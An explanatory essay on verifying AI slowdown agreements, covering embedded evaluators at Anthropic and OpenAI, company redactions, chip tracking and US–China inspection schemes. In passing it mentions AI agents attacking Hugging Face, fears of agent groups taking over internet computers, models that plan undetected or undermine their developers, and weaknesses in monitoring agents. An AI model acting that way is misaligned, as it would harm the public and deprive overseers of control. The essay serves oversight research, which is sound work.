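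In *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein found that observation at work has shifted from an organisation's results to the detailed activities of individuals. An AI agreement could mostly monitor results, such as the size of each training run.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a different reaction in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player received 120 points and could give some to a second player, who got double the amount given. Before the first player chose, the second could impose a minimum gift or leave the choice free. A selfish player would give nothing without a minimum, so imposing one appears to benefit the second player.

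Most players gave less when the other player imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 5 points, they gave about 12 on average, compared with 25 when they were free to choose. With a minimum of 10, they gave 17.5, compared with 23, and with a minimum of 20, they gave about 25, compared with 27. Many of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The lowest minimum reduced giving the most, because it offended people without forcing them to give much.

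Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions with 476 people in 2012. They again found that control reduced players' goodwill, but usually not by enough to outweigh its benefits. The game also tests the effect of a minimum requirement rather than inspection, and its players had some goodwill to lose, while rival AI companies may have very little. The result probably applies better to the companies' employees, whose willingness to volunteer information could matter a great deal to inspectors. Staff may resent inspection less if their company agreed to it and its rivals face the same rules.

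### What AI developers hide, and from whom

AI companies already keep many things back, some for reasons unrelated to breaking rules. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but showed customers only a summary of that reasoning. One of its stated reasons was competitive advantage, since a rival could use the full reasoning to train its own model.

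The Chinese company DeepSeek soon showed how valuable such material can be. In January 2025 it released R1, whose reasoning anyone could read, and trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples R1 had helped produce. One of these models solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had instead trained by trial and error solved 47 per cent. Google and Anthropic also began to summarise their models' reasoning for users in 2025.

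Withholding this reasoning from customers makes it harder for outside researchers to notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't. But a company that withholds it only for fear of rivals can still let a trusted evaluator read the full text.

Public disclosure has declined more broadly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 40 in the edition of December 2025. Four of the largest American developers all scored lower:

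| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |

The headline figure exaggerates the decline, because the later edition dropped some open companies and added several secretive ones. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49, and even that comparison is rough because the researchers changed many of the questions. IBM scored 95 in 2025, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, though IBM has fewer frontier secrets to protect than OpenAI.

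Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models. The scores don't show whom the companies wanted to keep this information from. A detailed list of training data might help a competitor, but it might also help an author suing for copyright infringement or a regulator looking for a breach of privacy law. A company could guard against the first danger by telling rivals less, but it could guard against the other two only by keeping the information from courts and regulators.

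A company can often avoid a regulator without breaking the law. If a rule applies only to models sold to the public, the company can keep its best model for internal use, as Houghton warned. Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by basing the rule on a model's abilities or the computing power behind it, and by treating companies more leniently when they report problems before someone else finds them.

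Governments are especially suspicious when the monitoring equipment comes from a rival. In May 2025 members of the US Congress proposed that exported AI chips should be able to verify their location, to help expose smuggling. On 31 July China's internet regulator cited the American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

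China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so security may have been partly a convenient argument. The fear is still reasonable, because a buyer can't easily confirm that a location-reporting feature does nothing else, and the country demanding it is the one the buyer least wants to trust. If Chinese companies switch to chips without trackers, American monitors may see less than before, and undeclared data centres will be harder to find. Both governments would have more reason to accept a device that their own engineers had helped to design and could take apart.

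Secrecy towards inspectors does more damage to an agreement than secrecy towards rivals, because rivals depend on the inspectors to report what they can't see themselves. Even without a hidden laboratory, a company could redact the important part of a report or leave employees afraid to speak openly. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 feared their case had left colleagues afraid in this way. A useful test would be to ask the company whom it is keeping each secret from. If the answer is only its competitors, it should be able to show the material to an inspector who is bound to keep it confidential. A company that still refuses may have something to hide, or it may expect the inspector to leak. Saddam Hussein had good grounds to suspect inspectors of leaking, even though he had destroyed his weapons years earlier.

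## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving desks and internal data to embedded evaluators. These are assessors from independent organisations who have continuing access to a company, ideally as much as an employee would have. They are the closest AI has come to the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, although those inspectors worked for the rival side and were there under a treaty, while the evaluators are there at the companies' invitation.

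Outsiders used to test AI models mostly just before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, explained why that is too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face long before anyone would have tested a finished product. Much of the danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model that staff are using.

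### Asking about unlocked doors

METR first tried to examine those procedures from outside. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI, then combine the results into a public industry-wide assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report that METR published in May 2026.

The METR employee who wrote on Planned Obsolescence in July described how this worked. METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make, then write questions that each had an obvious connection to the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The company's lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking the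 owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Because the companies could redact anything they had shared, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of it for months. Colleagues raised many new considerations once they were allowed to read it.

Still, one answer may have been useful to the companies themselves. All four said they did not use model designs that reason in a form people can't read. A developer that believed the other three would have less reason to explore such designs itself. But it would be relying on their word, because METR could not check their answers.

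### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misbehaving agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the entire internet.

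The essay proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
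3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei called the first "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and committed Anthropic to it immediately, whatever its competitors did. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

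Evaluators are a sensible first step because they can learn how a company works before there is any limit to enforce. Until a limit exists, they can't show a rival that the company is complying with one. They can only report on how the company behaves and how risky its models are.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants the government to be able to halt advanced development temporarily, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026). If Congress adopted the principles, American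 evaluators would no longer need an invitation from developers.

### Who decides what the evaluators see

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. The company also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

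A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI can ask any of them to remove confidential information or delay publication.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Who sets the questions | Limits on publication |
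|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The speed of AI research, and Anthropic's own risk reports | METR chooses its methods, but Anthropic can refuse requests for data | Anthropic can't veto a report but can redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the selected run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
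| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers | The two agreed on four claims to test | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | The two agreed on the scope, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
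| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The two agreed on the scope, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic's arrangement is broader than OpenAI's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI had to approve, have six weeks from early December and can use only a handful of models. They can't publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because competitors can't examine those models themselves. OpenAI's board safety committee will get the full findings, which might improve the company's decisions but won't reassure anyone outside it.

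Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. That right matters because, under an unusual rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers can then at least tell that information is missing, which they can't do with most company documents.

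### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

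METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. METR found that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and most of the team settled on about two for tasks with clear answers.

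METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI raised this to twice the old rate, an improvement of roughly two-thirds. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures can be true, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run. One employee told METR that people now tried many ideas they would once have skipped, while another thought hiring had probably mattered most.

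The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's private beliefs with its public statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private best estimate was just below two and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

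This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find things outsiders would miss. The public statement wasn't false, but a competitor or regulator who read it would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than its own figures implied.

### The redacted evidence

METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts of what might slow research down. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". But METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February risk report, contained no specific redactions requested by the company.

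Anthropic said it had removed information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable worry in a race. But nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell whether every redaction was needed for that purpose. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged in a post that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that Anthropic could still show the committee the full version in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The committee doesn't build AI models, so if Anthropic is worried only about competitors, its main reason to refuse would be fear of a leak. Anthropic could reduce that risk by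 letting a few named people read the report at its offices, or by asking a second evaluator to review METR's reasoning from the same evidence.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. A competitor could have learned more about Anthropic's intentions from this check than from any other part of the assessment, since a company that is serious about pacing should be willing to use scarce chips for safety. Anthropic may have had a good reason to cancel it, but a suspicious rival would notice that it cancelled the most informative check.

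### What a competitor could learn

If Google's managers read METR's assessment to decide whether they could slow down, they would learn that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, that extra chips weren't the reason, and that AI was probably doing much of the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The redactions protected Anthropic's methods, but the findings would still give Google a reason to hurry, because Anthropic had not slowed down.

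A report on whether a company had kept to a limit would be more useful. If Anthropic promised not to train a model above a certain size before March, METR could report only whether Anthropic had kept the promise and whether it had blocked access to any relevant evidence. Google would still need to trust METR.

Suppose Google thinks there is an even chance that Anthropic is keeping its promise. Suppose also that METR never reports a breach that didn't happen, but misses a real one 20 per cent of the time. A clean report then raises Google's estimate to 83 per cent. Now suppose Google suspects that METR would keep quiet about half the breaches it found, to avoid losing its access. Google would then expect a real breach to go unreported 60 per cent of the time, and a clean report would raise its estimate to 62.5 per cent. That is just below the two-thirds that a developer needed in the earlier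 example before it would hold back too.

Payment isn't the main problem. METR took no money from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

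Access and friendship may matter more than money to an evaluator's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

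METR's record is the best answer to this criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on evidence from elsewhere. In November it criticised the redactions while acknowledging that it might lose access in future as a result. If this record persuaded Google that METR would hide only one breach in five, a clean report would raise Google's estimate to about 74 per cent, which is enough.

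A Chinese developer might remain doubtful, since METR is an American organisation and the developer cannot check its work. The Chinese government could nominate its own evaluator, but Anthropic would then worry much more about its secrets.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

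The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also wrote in a letter that messages about the dismissals might have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that lets evaluators in still has secrets to protect, and an employee could break reasonable rules while meaning well. But the case would worry an evaluator even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what they may say will probably say less. OpenAI signed its agreement with Apollo Research five weeks later, and the agreement's confirmation rule gives the company more influence over what the public learns from staff.

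It would help if companies and evaluators published rules on what employees may discuss and promised not to punish anyone for a conversation that followed the rules. The evaluator could also hear complaints from staff who thought the company had broken that promise. Without these protections, a competitor should give less weight to an evaluator's statement that its interviews found no problems.

### Lessons from the banks

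Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside big banks. The comparison is accurate in that both work inside the companies they examine. American examiners spend years at the largest banks, attend meetings and read internal records. But the law entitles them to those records, and their agencies can fine a bank or order it to change its practices. A bank can't end their access because it dislikes what they find. Gyges rejects the comparison because METR has none of these powers.

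Banking also shows that access and legal power aren't enough if supervisors are slow to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them in time. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research makes a similar point about AI, warning that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

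American bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so one bank rarely learns what examiners think of another. Banks can still assume that their competitors face the same rules and penalties. AI companies can't yet assume this, so they need published findings more than banks do to reassure one another.

In 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators published stress test results for individual banks. They tested the 19 largest against the same hypothetical recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, which the government would supply if investors would not. Many economists credit the tests with calming the markets. The results were meant for investors rather than rival banks, but an AI agreement could borrow the method by giving every company the same test, publishing results by name and requiring those that fail to fix the problem. The Frontier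 Risk Report, which covered similar questions at four companies, is closer to that model than any of the separate arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The White House Accord

The US government has taken a small step towards common rules. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators but set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates with the White House's SI Force in early December.

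By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These commitments are voluntary and carry no stated penalty. They also set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet them by signing a contract on 31 December and receiving no findings for a year. Stan's list doesn't include publishing the findings, so a rival would learn only that the company had an auditor, which any company could hire whether or not it meant to be careful.

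The accord is more useful for its breadth. Google, Meta and SpaceX had made no arrangements as extensive as Anthropic's, and they now have the same deadlines as their competitors. If all six companies hire auditors with a serious mandate, none has to worry that it alone is exposing its problems. The others will also know if one misses a deadline. But the accord includes no Chinese developer, so it can reduce only the pressure that American companies put on each other.

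### Did rivals follow?

In the November essay, Amodei theorizes that they would because of a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and their competitors copy them to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that competitors then almost always take more interest in those practices.

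OpenAI's first response fits the theory. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised to match them. By November, OpenAI had scaled this back to limited pilots, so a competitor that had relied on the promise would have been disappointed within ten weeks. OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Altman had offered. OpenAI may broaden the access later, and Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027.

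The pilots are still worth having. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had already spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how it monitored its own AI agents, and found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, although METR has not verified this. The pilots and the exchange of loss curves show that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to respond to each other's openness.

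There is much less evidence of anyone slowing down. Anthropic is the main exception. It has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work. No competitor appears to have announced a similar delay in response.

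Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". At METR's latest rate, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 30 per cent in that time, so the delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. If investors reward a delay, a company that only wants to look careful may announce one too, so an announcement is weaker evidence of a company's intentions. The same reaction would also encourage any competitor that wants to slow down but fears its shareholders.

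Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that postpones only the release can still use the model to speed up its own research, and Anthropic already had a better model in private than any it sold. Delaying training also holds back the company's private capability, so it should reassure a competitor more.

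For now, competitors have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. METR's staff are on site and could probably confirm from computing records whether Anthropic really delayed the training run until January, and whether the chips were idle, serving customers or training something else in the meantime. Anthropic could let them publish what they find without revealing its algorithms.

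## Monitoring between the United States and China

METR can check Anthropic's records because the company invited it to. Neither the Chinese nor the American government has such an invitation from the other country's developers, so each has to start with what it can learn about the other's AI projects from outside.

### What satellites and chip records can show

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide. Satellites can photograph the construction site, cooling equipment and electrical substation, and infrared images can show the heat the building gives off once it is running. Analysts can use these images to make a rough estimate of the number of chips. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training AI, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, so a site with 140 megawatts can run about 100,000 of them. But the images can't show whether the chips are training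 a new model or serving customers, and an agreement on pacing would depend on that distinction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

Chip records could point to sites that satellites have missed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests requiring leading manufacturers to hand over detailed records of the chips they have made and sold. Auditors would compare the total computing power of those chips with the computing power at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity figures as a further check.

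The comparison would have to be very accurate. Suppose manufacturers have made 10 million advanced chips and auditors can find 9.9 million. The other 100,000 may have broken down, or the records may be wrong. But 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had needed less than that. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plutonium plants, where small measurement errors can add up to enough material for a bomb. But auditors can count chips one by one, and an agreement could give each chip a serial number and require inspectors to watch the destruction of broken ones.

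American officials already know something about China's supply of chips, because Nvidia needs licences to sell its better chips there, but they may soon know less. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saw few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy, as the Chinese tried to build their own. In the same week the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. These restrictions may slow Chinese developers down, but they push them towards chips for which the United States has no sales records. A full count of China's chips would need China's consent, and China would want to see American records in return.

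### How large a hidden project could be

Public estimates of how large a secret AI project could become before anyone found it are scarce. Some arithmetic at least shows what the answer depends on. Using the same figures for the H100, a hidden project would need this long to perform 10²⁶ operations:

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7 megawatts | 19 months |
| 14,000 | 20 megawatts | 7 months |
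| 50,000 | 70 megawatts | 2 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month |

A smaller project is harder to spot from space, but it takes longer, so other monitors have more time to find it. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, a seven-month project has a 48 per cent chance of finishing undetected. With a 25 per cent monthly chance of detection, that falls to 13 per cent. In the earlier example of a pact, cheating became unprofitable when the monthly chance of detection was about 10.5 per cent, so raising it from 10 to 10.5 per cent could decide whether such a pact held.

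These figures probably understate how hard hiding would be, since developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments before they train the final model. But newer chips are faster than the H100, and researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation. If they halved the amount needed, 7,000 chips could do the same job in seven months. An agreement that counted only large clusters would therefore have to lower its threshold over time.

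### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Monitors have to check that developers' declared uses of computing power are what they say they are, and that there are no undeclared uses, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. The scope is limited to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would leave most university research and small companies alone. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence:

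| Layer | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which programs a chip has run | Some versions are already common, but they have unsolved security problems | A government may have to trust chips made by a supplier it suspects |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but still have to develop the analysis | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
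| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at a site | Engineers could add them to existing data centres, but still have to develop the analysis | The checks probably need a separate secure cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Governments could start them soon | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
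| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Governments could start them soon | Some people can lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation, including a hidden site | Governments already do this | Third parties have trouble checking secret evidence |

Inspectors might combine spot checks of a developer's records with readings from power meters. The developer first records the work its chips did during a month. Inspectors pick parts of that work at random and repeat them on a small cluster that both countries have secured. If the results match, the inspectors have good evidence that the chips did what the developer recorded. Power meters in the data centre then give an estimate of how much computing the whole site did. If the recorded work accounts for only 95 per cent of that estimate, the developer has to explain the rest.

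At a site with 100,000 chips, that 5 per cent equals 5,000 chips. The method therefore needs precise meters and a good estimate of how much power each kind of work should use, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems. Both countries would also have to inspect the equipment before installing it. Tamper-evident seals and enclosures could show whether anyone had interfered with a device between visits, but Baker and colleagues think engineers still have to design suitable server enclosures.

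They expect that it will remain possible to evade the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance much sooner. If each of the six layers had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation and they worked independently, a violation would have only a 12 per cent chance of escaping them all. With only the three layers that rely on people, that chance would rise to 34 per cent. Even that is optimistic, because the three could all fail together if the secret were known only to a few loyal employees, which would make it hard for whistleblowers, interviewers and spies to uncover.

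Whistleblowers would also take a greater risk under an international agreement than inside one company. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to American inspectors might be charged with espionage, and so might an American who reported one to Chinese inspectors. Each country would need to pass a law beforehand to protect people who made such reports, and employees would have to trust their government to obey it.

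Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They agreed that many of the ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but argued that greater access could often replace them. For example, governments that could not yet trust a device to report on a data centre might send inspectors instead. Political will could make up for some missing technology, although each side would have to reveal more.

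Verification could do harm even if it worked perfectly. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A mechanism that let one government switch off another's chips would be especially dangerous, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also point out that proving compliance is only useful if the rule is good. For example, inspectors might correctly confirm that no model exceeded a size limit while smaller models became dangerous.

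### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would rely almost entirely on access instead of technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, where they could walk around offices and data centres, question employees and examine equipment. They could also read everything a head of security can read, including messages, work logs, code and records of how the company used its chips, but they couldn't change anything.

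AI Frontiers argues that companies already collect most of what the inspectors would need. They keep logs of experiments and computing jobs, and AI Frontiers reports that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to train AI. A company would mainly have to let the inspectors read these records. The inspectors could then use AI agents to search the records for possible violations and investigate suspicious cases in person.

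That much access would allow detailed rules. To stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, inspectors could first check whether the jobs that used the most computing power were research into new capabilities. They could limit how long AI agents worked on their own and forbid agents from starting training runs. They could also compare a model before and after its later training, and stop its release if it had improved too much. Training that made models safer could continue. A cap on pretraining loss would not cover most later training.

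The case for whole-lab inspection is that governments could begin without inventing anything, and that the secrets it would reveal are already leaking. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss discoveries in chat rooms that many colleagues can read. Spies can bribe or threaten employees, or break into their computers. AI Frontiers concludes that the methods of a country racing at full speed would soon reach its rival anyway. If so, the country would give up little by admitting inspectors.

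That argument is stronger for some secrets than for others. If a rival would normally obtain a company's discovery after six months, an inspection that revealed it immediately would make the company lose six months of exclusive use. If the rival would normally have it after two weeks, the company would lose little. AI Frontiers gives good reasons to expect leaks but doesn't estimate how long they take, and a six-month delay matters a great deal in a field where models' time horizons double in less than four months. Some secrets also leak more easily than others. One employee can take a simple idea to a rival, but probably not a record of every failed experiment.

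Inspectors might also see customers' data and work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. Read-only access would prevent them from altering this material, but they could still remember what they read. AI Frontiers compares its plan to the American and Russian inspections that counted nuclear warheads, but those inspections did not teach inspectors how to build better warheads. During the INF negotiations, the United States dropped its own proposal for inspections anywhere at any time because of what Soviet inspectors might have seen in America. Whole-lab inspection would make the trade-off between transparency and security especially severe.

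Open inspection could be worth some extra leakage even if both countries had excellent spies. If spies already learn so much, they might also notice a forbidden training run, but a company that had slowed down couldn't count on them to let its rival know.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Inspectors at a known company might notice missing chips or ask why a leading researcher no longer came to work, but they can't read the logs of an undeclared laboratory. AI Frontiers relies on chip records, satellites and electricity use to find such sites. The arithmetic above suggests that these methods would work well against a project with 100,000 chips and much less well against one with 14,000. Chips made before the agreement would cause the most trouble, because nobody tracked them for later inspection. Whole-lab inspection would therefore work better if the two governments started counting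 chips several years before they agreed to slow down.

### Why would the leader agree?

A country that expects to win the AI race has the most to lose from letting its rival monitor its AI development. AI Frontiers argues in response that the main dangers, including mass unemployment, terrorism and loss of control, would hurt both countries whichever one created them. It predicts that a frightening event will make politicians in both countries want to slow AI development.

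Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth 2, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. An inspected slowdown is worth 6. The country's decision depends on how likely it is to win and how likely the race is to end in catastrophe:

| Chance of winning | Value of a safe race | A slowdown is better if the risk of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2 | 35% |
| 70% | 7.6 | 21% |
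| 50% | 6 | 0% |
| 30% | 4.4 | Any level, even zero |

If secrets leak anyway and the follower keeps catching up as a result, the leader's chance of winning may be closer to 50 per cent than 90, and it should accept a slowdown at a much lower level of risk. But the leader has to believe this, and the American government doesn't seem to. Bessent said that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The follower in this example prefers a slowdown even if racing is perfectly safe, so its support for one is little evidence of how seriously it takes the danger. American officials can therefore reasonably suspect that China wants a pause to catch up, although China might also have better reasons.

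The United States could ask for something in return for its lead, or offer China something to make inspection more attractive. Baker and colleagues mention that the United States might allow more chip sales to buyers who accepted monitoring. American export controls block harmless uses of advanced chips along with military ones because officials can't check what buyers do with them. With monitoring, China would get chips it could not otherwise buy, American companies would earn more, and American officials would learn where the chips were. But the dispute over the H20 shows how suspicious China would be of monitoring equipment designed only by Americans.

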